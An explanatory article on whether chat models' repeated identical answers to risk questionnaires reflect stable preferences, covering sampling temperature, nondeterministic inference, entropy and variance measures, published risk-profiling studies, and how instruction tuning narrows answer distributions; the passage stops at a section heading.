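# Do chat models give the same answer every time to questions about themselves, and what does that mean for measuring their preferences?

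## What happens when a chat model answers a questionnaire

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To measure a chat model's personality, values or attitude to risk, researchers give it questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. In one item from a common risk questionnaire, people rate how likely they are to go bungee jumping off a tall bridge, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Suppose a researcher sends this item to a chat model 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and the model answers "3" every time.

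The average is 3.00 and the standard deviation is zero, so by the textbook formula the average has no sampling error. That result is suspicious, because the researcher may have measured the model's preference only once, rather than 30 times.

Questions that ask the model to describe or rate itself are called self-report questions. With people, it makes sense to ask such a question more than once, because their mood, memory and circumstances change between answers. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) draws on a Swiss and German study in which 109 people rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart. The two ratings correlated at only 0.54, and for about a third of the people they differed by two points or more on an 11-point scale. Among American households that answered a similar question in 2007 and 2009, the correlation was 0.47, though the financial crisis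 fell in between and some of the change was real. A chat model in a new conversation starts from the same weights and the same text as before, and what differs from run to run is mostly a random draw, so it is important to know what distribution the answers are drawn from.

Contreras (2026) used the 30-run design in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, giving 300 items to 25 models 30 times each. Of these items, 240 used a five-point scale, and the other 60 described a scenario with four options. Contreras still counted each model as a single respondent in the statistical analysis, because repeated runs of one model are not independent.

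### The risk instruments

The bungee item is from the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), which lists 30 activities from five areas of life: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. Respondents rate each activity on seven labelled points. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used the scale to check whether models they had trained on lottery choices showed the same attitude to risk in other areas of life. An earlier study with a 50-item version, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), required stable answers before going further, because a model whose scores swung from one round to the next would have no risk personality to study.

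Financial planners have long used the 13-item scale of John Grable and Ruth Lytton. Each item has two to four options with hidden scores, and the total places the respondent in one of five bands from low to high risk tolerance. In one item, the respondent is on a game show and chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000, which score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The 5% chance is also worth the most on average ($5,000, against $2,500 for each of the middle options). A model that chose only by average payout would therefore get the top score for risk-taking on this item.

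The shortest questionnaire has one question, in which respondents rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (unwilling) to 10 (fully prepared), either in general or in one area such as financial matters.

Lottery choices test a model's attitude to risk without asking it to describe itself. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave current models such choices in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. One option offers a 50% chance of 20 units of play money and otherwise nothing, and the other pays a sure amount between 5 and 15. The sure amount at which a model is indifferent between the two is its certainty equivalent. A certainty equivalent well below 10, the average payoff of the gamble, means the model is risk-averse.

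Ratings give a model's stated preference, which is what it says it prefers or would do. Choices in a task give its revealed preference, which is what those choices imply it prefers. Some studies collect both. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked 30 models to classify themselves as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and then asked how much of 10 dollars each would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake.

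### From the prompt to the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a single digit is normally one token. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and from these the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

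Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the softmax formula with temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of token *i*, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the probability of drawing that token. With only two candidates, everything depends on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature:

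$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{gap}/T}}$$

A high temperature does not guarantee varied answers. If a model is choosing between "3" and "4", and the logit for "3" is higher by 4, it answers "3" with a probability of 98.2% at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the effective gap halves to 2 and the probability falls to 88.1%. But if the original gap is 8, the effective gap at temperature 2 is 4, so the probability of "3" is again 98.2%.

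The same arithmetic gives the probability of getting "3" thirty times in a row, as in the opening case. If each independent draw has a 98.2% chance of being "3", this happens about 58% of the time. At 88.1% it happens about 2% of the time, and with a score gap of 8 at temperature 1 it happens 99% of the time. We should therefore expect thirty 3s in a row when the gap in scores is large, whatever caused the gap.

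The seven probabilities for "1" to "7" make up the model's answer distribution for that exact prompt. When an item has a one-digit answer, a single computation produces the whole distribution, so a researcher who can see the probabilities doesn't need to sample. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives the expected score. Seven of the models in the study by Contreras exposed their probabilities, and for these the average over 30 runs agreed almost perfectly with the expected score (a mean correlation of .999). Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, calculated DOSPERT scores directly from the probabilities of the rating tokens instead of sampling. Researchers still sample because, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*, commercial services rarely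 give out the probabilities.

All of this also holds for a base model, which is the same model before its developer trained it to follow instructions and converse. A base model has learned to continue text, so it might follow the bungee item with an answer or with the next item of the questionnaire. Researchers therefore usually end the prompt where only a rating would fit and compare the probabilities of the digits. An instruction-tuned model, the technical name for a chat model, replies to the item. Wang and colleagues gave both kinds the Grable and Lytton scale. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 27.76 on average and the instruction-tuned version scored 25.64. Both scores are in the middle band, but similar averages can come from very different distributions of answers.

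### Peaked answers, temperature 0 and identical computation

A run of identical answers can come from the model, the sampling software or the hardware, and papers do not always distinguish between these causes.

An answer distribution is peaked when nearly all the probability is on one answer. The peak comes from the model and the prompt, and doesn't require a special setting. *Artificial Finance* (2025) used a temperature of 0.7, yet the models' answers to at least five of the 14 questions had a standard deviation of zero.

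At temperature 0, the sampling formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score. It picks "3" whether "3" has a probability of 99.9% or only a narrow lead over "4", so the answers can't be used to tell how peaked the distribution is. Using temperature 0 can also change the expected score. Didenko and colleagues cite a worked example by the statistician Evan Miller in which going from temperature 1 to 0 on true-or-false questions raised it from 2/3 to 3/4.

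Bit-identical computation means that the hardware produces the same scores, down to the last binary digit, each time it receives the same prompt. This is possible at any temperature. SGLang, an open program for running language models, offers such a mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, for each request. An experimenter who set the temperature to 1 but carelessly left the seed unchanged could collect thirty copies of the same draw.

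Hosted models, which run on a company's servers, usually lack this property, so their output can vary even at temperature 0. Atil and colleagues asked five models the same test questions ten times each, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and the full text was not identical across all ten runs for any question. On a simpler task, judging whether a described path returns to its start, the final answers agreed for 99.6% of the questions and the full text for 46%.

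The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds them affects the last digits of the sum. A hosted service processes many users' requests together in batches, and a different batch size can change the order of addition. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's diagnosis that batch size varies with server load, and that this is the main reason identical requests get different replies. A change in the last digits matters only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. This happens many times in a long reply, however, and one different token can change the rest of the text. Didenko and colleagues report that in the company's own test, 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. After engineers made the computation independent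 of batch size, all 1,000 were the same.

Models run on a researcher's own machine tend to give more repeatable answers. Atil and colleagues got fully repeatable output from a small Llama model run on local hardware without the usual speed optimisations. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, got the same result with a small Llama on a Mac, but found no setting that made all their models repeatable. The SGLang mode that makes output repeatable also runs about 34% slower on average.

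Probably little of this carries over to the bungee item. The tests above had right and wrong answers, and Atil and colleagues found that agreement fell as replies grew longer. Rounding errors are very unlikely to change a one-digit rating when the gap between the top two scores is wide.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model generates a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, before it answers. The final digit depends on the chain, and the chain is itself a random draw. The probability of an answer *a* to a prompt *x* is then an average over all the chains *c* that the model might produce:

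$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)$$

Suppose that 60% of the model's chains of reasoning end in a case for "5" and 40% in a case for "2". Once a chain is finished, the matching digit may have a probability of 99%, so a researcher who looked only at that last step would conclude that the model is nearly certain. But thirty fresh runs would give a mixture of 5s and 2s. Researchers can't read such a model's answer distribution from a single computation, so they have to sample whole replies.

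The evidence on how much reasoning models vary is mixed. Wang and colleagues describe them as very volatile on DOSPERT, and say they sometimes gave a separate recommendation for each of several scenarios or never reached an answer. These were preliminary remarks in a study of models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Mikaelson and colleagues gave their lottery choices to four frontier models in 2026, with reasoning left at the provider's default setting, and three of the four hardly varied. They attribute this to newer models' tendency to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. If every chain of reasoning reaches the same result, differences between the chains don't make the answers vary.

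### Measuring the spread

Entropy expresses in bits how spread out an answer distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely, which gives 2.81 bits on a seven-point scale. In the two-option example, it is 0.13 bits when the more likely answer has a probability of 98.2% and 0.53 bits when that probability is 88.1%. Entropy ignores the distance between answers. An even split between "3" and "4" and an even split between "1" and "7" both have an entropy of one bit, although the variance is 0.25 in the first case and 9 in the second. Low-entropy distributions are often called "near-deterministic", but the term means little without a measure and a cut-off, such as a probability of at least 98% for the top answer.

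Variance itself comes in two kinds here. Within-prompt variance is how much the answers differ when a researcher sends the identical prompt again. Between-prompt variance is how much the average answer differs across wordings, option orders or formats of the same question. If version *j* of the question has the average answer $\mu_j$ and the variance $\sigma_j^2$, and each version is equally common, the two add up to the total:

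$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } \sigma_j^2}_{\text{within-prompt}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu_j}_{\text{between-prompt}}$$

If one wording of the bungee item always produces "3" and another always produces "5", the within-prompt variance is zero and the between-prompt variance is 1. A researcher who used only the first wording would not discover that the answer depends on the wording.

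Mikaelson and colleagues measured both kinds of spread, which they call sampling stability and perturbation stability. They presented each of eleven sure amounts 50 times at temperature 1.0. The standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.002 units for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four by this measure, although they describe it as the most stable. Its certainty equivalent also shifted by 1.459 units depending on whether it saw the eleven amounts together or one at a time, while those of the other three models did not shift.

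Even a model that scores zero on both counts may be repeating its answer for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models. Five of them, mostly small open models, returned the same number for every item, including both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

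Researchers have offered three explanations for why models repeat their answers. The first is that the model has a stable risk preference and reports it. Ouyang and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves predicted their investments, and they interpret the finding this way. The second is that training has fixed how the model describes itself, regardless of how it behaves. Contreras proposes this to explain self-reports that barely match behaviour. The third is that whether a model repeats its answer depends on the question, the model and the set-up. This view draws on work such as *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which varied model size, persona and reasoning mode across 25 open models and more than two million responses.

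## The view that repeated identical answers show a stable preference

On this view, a preference is a disposition to choose the same way in the same situation, so repeated identical choices are evidence of a preference and unexplained variation is evidence against one. Someone who picks tea over coffee every morning prefers tea. If they picked tea only half the time, with nothing to explain the difference, we would say they had no preference between the two. Researchers who take this view conclude that a model that rates its attitude to risk the same way in 30 runs has a stable attitude and is describing it.

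### The argument from repetition

It is hard to put people in the same situation twice. In the Swiss and German study behind *Same Person, Different Advice*, repeated answers to questions about willingness to take risks correlated at 0.68 on average. For the American households that answered in 2007 and 2009, noise accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of the variance in how their answers changed, and real changes of attitude account for the rest.

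A model in a new conversation has no changing moods or circumstances, so if it has a preference, its answers should be far steadier than a person's. On this view, a model that answers 3 to the bungee item all thirty times is giving the result we should expect from a good measurement.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything or where the preference came from. Economists attribute preferences to people based only on their choices. If training has made a model pick the cautious option whenever it faces a risk, it has given the model a preference for caution, much as an upbringing can give a person one. Showing that an answer comes from training therefore isn't enough to refute the view.

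The weak step is the one from "the model would give this answer again" to "the model prefers what the answer describes". Repetition does establish a disposition, but it may only be a disposition to produce the digit 3 after this particular text. How much repetition supports the larger claim depends on how often models with no risk preference would also repeat themselves. If *R* stands for a run of identical answers, Bayes' rule gives:

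$$\frac{P(\text{preference} \mid R)}{P(\text{no preference} \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{preference})}{P(R \mid \text{no preference})} \times \frac{P(\text{preference})}{P(\text{no preference})}$$

Suppose 95% of models with a risk preference would give thirty identical answers. If only 10% of models without one would do the same, thirty identical answers multiply the odds that a model has a preference by 9.5. If 80% would, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2. Nobody knows the true percentage for models without a preference, but it isn't zero, since Meyer and colleagues found five models that gave the same number for all 300 items of a personality inventory.

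### Fifty models and five tasks

In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), Ouyang, Yun and Zheng put five tasks to 50 models, 100 times each. They accessed the models up to January 2025. GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among them, along with many small open models. The first two tasks are self-report questions and the other three ask for a choice. Because they publish an average and a standard deviation for each model and each question, it is possible to count how many models never varied:

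| Task | Scale | Models with one answer in every run | Median standard deviation within a model | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify yourself as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving | three types | 14 of 50 | – | – |
| Rate your willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 11 of 50 | 0.7 | 0.0 and 8.1 |
| Invest in an asset with a 33% chance of winning | $0 to $10 | 6 of 50 | 1.7 | 0.0 and 9.6 |
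| Choose one of six gambles | 1 to 6 | 9 of 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 and 6.0 |
| Divide money between shares and bonds | 0 to 10 | 4 of 50 | 1.0 | 1.9 and 9.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a "remarkably stable" risk persona, although on every task, most of the models gave more than one answer. They also argue that time, place and earlier answers couldn't have affected the output, because the weights were fixed and each question was separate. That is true, but it would also be true of a model with no preferences.

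The best support for this view comes from the self-classification question. Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the three types in every run, and 14 models still chose the same type each time they answered, so they were repeating the content of the answer rather than its position in the list. Another five chose the same type at least 95% of the time. Shuffling matters because some models favour a position. In the July 2024 version of the study, they dropped many smaller models that kept choosing the last option, whatever it was. With a fixed order, such a model would have looked perfectly stable.

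The ratings from 0 to 10 support this view less. If each model were reporting its own preference, ratings should vary more between models than within each model. The variance within a model averages 1.2, and the variance between the models' averages is 1.7. The second figure falls to 0.9 without Baichuan2-7B-Chat, which answered 0 every time. Of the 11 models that gave the same rating every time, nine gave 7. Among those nine, Sea-Lion-7B always classified itself as risk-loving, Qwen1.5-14B as risk-neutral, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as risk-averse.

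Some of the repetition also comes from the sampling temperature, since low temperatures make answers repeat more often. Ouyang and colleagues left the open models at their default temperatures, typically between 0.3 and 0.7.

### When variation is compatible with a preference

The investment task complicates the other half of the argument, that variation counts against a preference. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview invested an average of $4.10 of its $10, with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for amounts between $0 and $10 with that average, about $4.92, so the model must have invested either everything or nothing in nearly every run.

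The wording of the task may explain this. The prompt offers a 67% chance to lose the stake and a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet". If the winner also keeps the stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67). If the winnings include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 1). A risk-neutral model, which maximizes the average payout, should invest everything on the first reading and nothing on the second. o1-preview classified itself as risk-neutral in 90% of its answers, so it could have had a steady preference but interpreted the question in two ways, though only its chains of reasoning could confirm that.

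### Larger stakes and refusals

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether models kept their ranking when the amounts were larger. The 2024 version of their paper covers 30 models from late 2023. They asked each model the double-or-nothing investment question 100 times with $10, then repeated it with $100 and $500. At $10, average investments ranged from $0.71 for Llama-2-70b-chat to $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b, which invested the full amount every time. A model's rank at $10 explained 53% of the variance in ranks at $100 and 55% at $500.

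The 2025 version used stakes of $10, $100 and $1,000. For the choice between shares and bonds, the models' ranks at $10 explained 73% of the variance at $100 and 95% at $1,000. In the other two choice tasks, the figures were between 45% and 64%. As the sums grew, the models therefore stayed in roughly the same order, which is better evidence of a preference than repetition of one prompt.

The measured spread is too small wherever models refused to answer. In both versions, Ouyang and colleagues filled in a refusal to name an amount with the model's own average. If a share *r* of the runs are refusals, the variance shrinks accordingly:

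$$s^2_{\text{filled}} \approx (1 - r)\, s^2_{\text{answered}}$$

With 40 refusals in 100 runs, a standard deviation of 1.00 becomes 0.77. A refusal is also a different response to the same prompt. A model that refused 40 times and invested $5 the other 60 times would get a standard deviation of zero, even though its responses varied.

Ouyang and colleagues say that refusals were rare, but one of their figures is hard to explain without them. On the six gambles, Baichuan-13B-Chat has an average of 5.42 and a standard deviation of 0.22, but whole-number scores with that average can't have a standard deviation below 0.49. Filling in many missing answers with the average could produce a standard deviation that low, and so could a typing error. Refusals matter for newer models too, since Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5.

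### Stable totals and changing answers

Most other risk studies report the spread of a questionnaire's total score. The total can stay nearly constant while individual answers change, because higher scores on some items can offset lower scores on others.

*Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* reports how much the scores of six models from 2023 and 2024 varied over five rounds of the 50-item DOSPERT, with each total given as a percentage of the 250-point maximum. The standard deviation ranged from 0.36 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2.23 for Llama 3.2-3B. In a single round with 12 models, totals ranged from 38.4 to 61.2, so models differed from each other much more than each one varied between rounds. The paper concludes from this that models have stable and distinctive risk profiles. At least one published entry is wrong, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is listed with an average of 70.19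 but a lowest score of 38 and a highest of 40.

The reported results don't include repeat rates for single items, but the totals allow a rough estimate of how much the answers varied. If the answers vary independently, the variances of the 50 items add up to the variance of the total. For Llama 3.2-3B, the variance of the total is about 31 squared points, or 0.62 per item, which is a standard deviation of about 0.8 on a five-point scale. Its answers to a typical item could therefore have moved by nearly a point from round to round while the total looked steady. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the variance of the total is only 0.8 squared points, about what three items would produce if they switched evenly between neighbouring answers and the other 47 never changed. The estimate fails if a model's answers depend on its earlier ones, and five rounds are too few to make it precise.

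Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, ran a seven-question investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times on three models from 2024. They describe the answers as having "very small variance", but report that only Gemini 1.5 Pro was consistent, with an average risk score of 20.00. Llama 3.1 70B varied somewhat and averaged 19.68, while GPT-4o varied most and averaged 24.68. These scores are again totals for the whole questionnaire. For single questions, Cho and colleagues test whether the models differ from each other, but don't report how often each model repeated its answer.

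A few single-question results do appear incidentally in a second experiment, where each model was told to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, with 100 runs for each instruction. The test for differences between the three groups could not be run on Gemini's answers about how long it would invest, because all 300 were identical. Neither of the other two models gave the same answer to any question in all 300 runs.

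Gemini's risk score changed with its instructions, averaging 9.70 when it was told to be risk-averse and 34.00 when it was told to be risk-seeking. This doesn't rule out a preference, because people can play a role too. But even the default prompt asked the model to suppose that it was an individual investor, so its steady score of 20 under that prompt may describe an imagined investor rather than the model.

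*Artificial Finance* asked seven models 14 questions 100 times each, took each model's median answer to each question, and calculated the standard deviation of the seven medians. The zero standard deviations it reports mean that all seven models had the same median answer. The 100 answers from any one model may still have varied.

Outside the subject of risk, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gives repeat rates by question for moral judgements about healthcare. It covers 19 model configurations, each asked ten times per condition. Depending on the question, the median share of runs with a model's most common answer was between 63% and 84%. The researchers compare this with a chance level of 20% on a five-point scale, which is too low, because the most common answer in ten random picks from five options takes about 38% of the picks on average. The models still repeated themselves far more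 often than they would by chance, but typically not every time.

### Repetition in decisions

Newer models have repeated their decisions as well as their ratings. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 three simulated jobs: flying a drone through wind, judging how urgently a patient needs care, and investing a portfolio. In each job, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how cautiously to act. The researchers repeated each condition 30 times, clearing the model's memory in between.

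Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable. Its danger ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2% of their average, and among runs with similar ratings it made its most common decision 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 was the main exception, with corresponding figures of 16.1% and 80.3%. In the task with patients, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time. But the exception depends on the task. In the investment task, which is closest to the risk questionnaires, Grok 4 made its most common decision 97% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 70%.

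These figures are averages for each job, not repeat rates for single items, and none of the questions asked the models about themselves. The decision figures also overstate repetition, because Sun and colleagues compared only runs in which the model had rated the danger similarly. Qwen3-Max scores 100% on the drone task, although the standard deviation of its danger ratings there was 51.6% of their average.

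Sun and colleagues define a risk attitude as a stable disposition across different areas of life, so they also ranked the models from cautious to aggressive in each job. When they leave out Grok 4, the other five models keep the same order in all three jobs. But Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two jobs, and including it lowers the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the others to 0.33. All six models fell within a narrow part of the range covered by 100 human participants.

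Mikaelson and colleagues do measure how closely repeated runs agree on a single risk item, the choice between a gamble and a sure amount. They ran it on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and on the four frontier models. Agreement rose with almost every new generation. Over the same period, the full-size models became less risk-averse. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

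If Mikaelson and colleagues are right, newer models repeat their lottery choices because they calculate the average payout each time. On the dispositional account, always choosing the higher average payout is still a preference, namely risk neutrality. But a model has no average payout to calculate when it answers a self-report question, such as how willing it is to go bungee jumping, so stable lottery choices can't show that a stable rating reflects an underlying preference.

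### What defenders of the view still have to show

A person who prefers tea asks for it whichever drink the waiter names first, and then drinks it. A preference about risk likewise shouldn't depend on how a question is worded. Defenders of the view therefore need to show that a model expresses the same attitude toward risk when researchers reword the question, and that it acts on that attitude when it makes decisions.

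Identical answers to one prompt can't settle either point. For example, in data from Ouyang and colleagues, the small open model Gemma-2-2B chose "risk-averse" in every run where it classified itself, but it rated its willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10 in all 100 runs of the rating question. It then invested nothing in all 100 runs of the investment task.

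## The view that training, not preference, makes the answers identical

Gemma-2-2B's three answers are hard to explain as reports of a single attitude to risk. They are easier to explain if training makes a chat model repeat its most likely answer. On this view, instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, also pushes most of the probability onto one answer, even when nothing is at stake. The model would then give bungee jumping the same rating thirty times whether or not it had a preference about risk.

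A good way to test this view is to ask both the base model and its tuned version a question on which no answer is better than any other. If the base model spreads its probability over many answers and the tuned version repeats one, the repetition probably comes from the training in between.

### Choosing a random number

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 open models for a random whole number between 1 and a maximum that ranged from 5 to 100. He calculated the probability of every number instead of sampling. A number such as 17 can take more than one token, so he multiplied the probability of its tokens by the probability that the reply then ends:

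$$P(n) = P(\text{tokens of } n) \times P(\text{reply ends after } n)$$

Without the second factor, the probability of "1" would include replies that continue to "17".

The prompt for the base versions contained two solved examples followed by the question. The prompt for the tuned versions contained the question in their usual chat format and started the reply with "Answer:", so that both versions had to produce a number at the same point. Both versions gave usable replies for 15 models.

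Ansari measures how far the entropy of each distribution falls short of the maximum, which is 4.91 bits for the numbers 1 to 30. The table converts his results for six of the 15 pairs into plain entropy:

| Model | Entropy of base version (bits) | Entropy of tuned version (bits) | Most likely number, base | Most likely number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | below 0.01 | 5 | 17 |
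| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.07 | 0.07 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.65 | 0.58 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.85 | 2.70 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.87 | 3.74 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.82 | 4.61 | 17 | 17 |

Entropy fell from the base version to the tuned one in all 15 pairs. The median was 4.71 bits for the base versions and 2.68 for the tuned ones, equivalent to narrowing the choice from 26 equally likely numbers to about six. The size of the fall varied a lot. Three tuned models put more than 99% of their probability on one number, while SmolLM2's most likely number had only 7%.

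The tuned Gemma 3 4B picks 17 with a probability of 99.96%, so thirty requests would produce thirty 17s about 99% of the time. The Bayes calculation lacked a figure for how often models without a preference repeat themselves, and Ansari's probabilities give a rough estimate. They imply that about 24% of the tuned models would return the same number thirty times. If 95% of models with a risk preference would repeat their rating thirty times, and 24% of those without one would too, thirty identical ratings would multiply the odds of a preference by about 4. This is only a rough guide, since the 24% comes from requests for random numbers rather than ratings.

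The favourite number differed between models. On the range from 1 to 30, seven of the 15 tuned models favoured 17, three favoured 15, three favoured 14, and the other two favoured 23 and 25. The base version's favourite didn't predict the tuned version's. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, more than it gave any other number, but the tuned version gave 17 only 0.04% and put 99.3% on 15. Ansari concludes that tuning makes models concentrate on one number without teaching them any particular one.

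Models agreed much more on short ranges, which are closer in length to a rating scale. Ansari ran most tuned models twice, with and without the "Answer:" opening. For the range 1 to 10, the most likely number was 7 in 28 of these 33 tests, and in 11 of 16 tests of base models. In the data from Ouyang and colleagues, nine of the 11 models that always gave the same rating of their willingness to take risks gave 7. That could be a coincidence, because their scale started at 0 and 7 is a sensible rating for a moderately bold respondent. But some models may have rated themselves 7 because they tend to produce that number.

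Ansari's evidence has limits. None of the models has more than eight billion parameters, and eight of the 15 pairs belong to the Qwen family, so the pairs are not 15 independent tests. He also used one main wording and had to give the base and tuned versions prompts in different formats.

### More confidence without better answers

Random numbers are an unusual case, because a good reply requires variety. On questions with a right answer, a model's answers could become more concentrated simply because it has learned more. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense. They divided the entropy of each model's answers by the maximum possible entropy, so 0 means the model is certain of one answer and 1 means an even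 spread across the options.

Entropy fell in all nine comparisons, but accuracy did not rise consistently. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Qwen's entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.13 while its accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7%. The average gap between the probability it assigned to its answers and how often they were right grew from 4 to 21 percentage points. This gap grew in all nine comparisons as the tuned models became overconfident.

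Proskurina and colleagues also asked each model to state the probability that its answer was correct, which is a self-report question. On MMLU, tuning raised Llama's average stated confidence from 48% to 92%, but raised its accuracy only from 64% to 68%.

The effect on the wording of longer replies was less clear. When the models wrote five explanations for each answer, the tuned versions' explanations were more alike than the untuned versions' in all nine comparisons. But the share of distinct word pairs, another measure of variety, fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model repeat the same answer while the wording of its explanations still varies.

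### Why rewarding the best reply reduces variety

Developers usually tune a model in stages. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose that 60% of people would answer "3" to the bungee item and 40% would answer "4", and that the reward for a reply is the share of people who agree with it. If *p* is the model's probability of answering "3", its average reward is:

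$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is highest when *p* is 1, so training for reward pushes the model towards answering "3" every time, even though 40% of people would have said "4".

Imitation works differently. It penalises the model for giving a low probability to the answers people actually gave, and the average penalty is:

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so a model that imitates varied answers perfectly also reproduces their variety. But if every example shows the same reply to a question, the model learns to repeat that reply.

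Reward can favour one answer even when two are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two answers changes in an idealised version of this training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage of answer *i*, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. Suppose a model answers "3" half the time and "4" 30% of the time, and refuses in the remaining 20%. Either number earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both numbers have an advantage of 0.2. But the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so "3" increases its lead over "4". This happens because the model produces "3" more often, so training reinforces it more often.

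Sinha and colleagues overstate this effect when they say it makes collapse onto a few answers inevitable, even with equal rewards. By their own formula, if every possible reply earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. In the example, the push also weakens as refusals disappear, because the average reward approaches 1.

Developers also commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the distribution that is best under such a penalty:

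$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{V(a)/\tau}$$

In this formula, $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting model's probability of answer *a*, $V(a)$ is the reward, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, so the model can't collapse completely onto one answer. Two answers with equal rewards also keep their original ratio of probabilities.

A small difference in reward can still nearly eliminate an answer. If "3" and "4" start out equally likely, "3" earns 0.4 more and $\tau$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of "3" by $e^4$, or about 55. Its probability rises from 50% to 98.2%, so thirty answers will all be "3" more often than not. Such differences are likely in practice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to favour conventional replies,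 even among equally correct ones.

The mathematics therefore shows how training could produce repetition, but not how much of a particular model's repetition comes from reward. Ansari tested only finished models, so his comparisons can't separate the effects of different training stages. Skobelev and colleagues also cite research that found some model families lost most of their variety during supervised training, and others during a later stage based on human preferences.

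### Restoring variety with human answers

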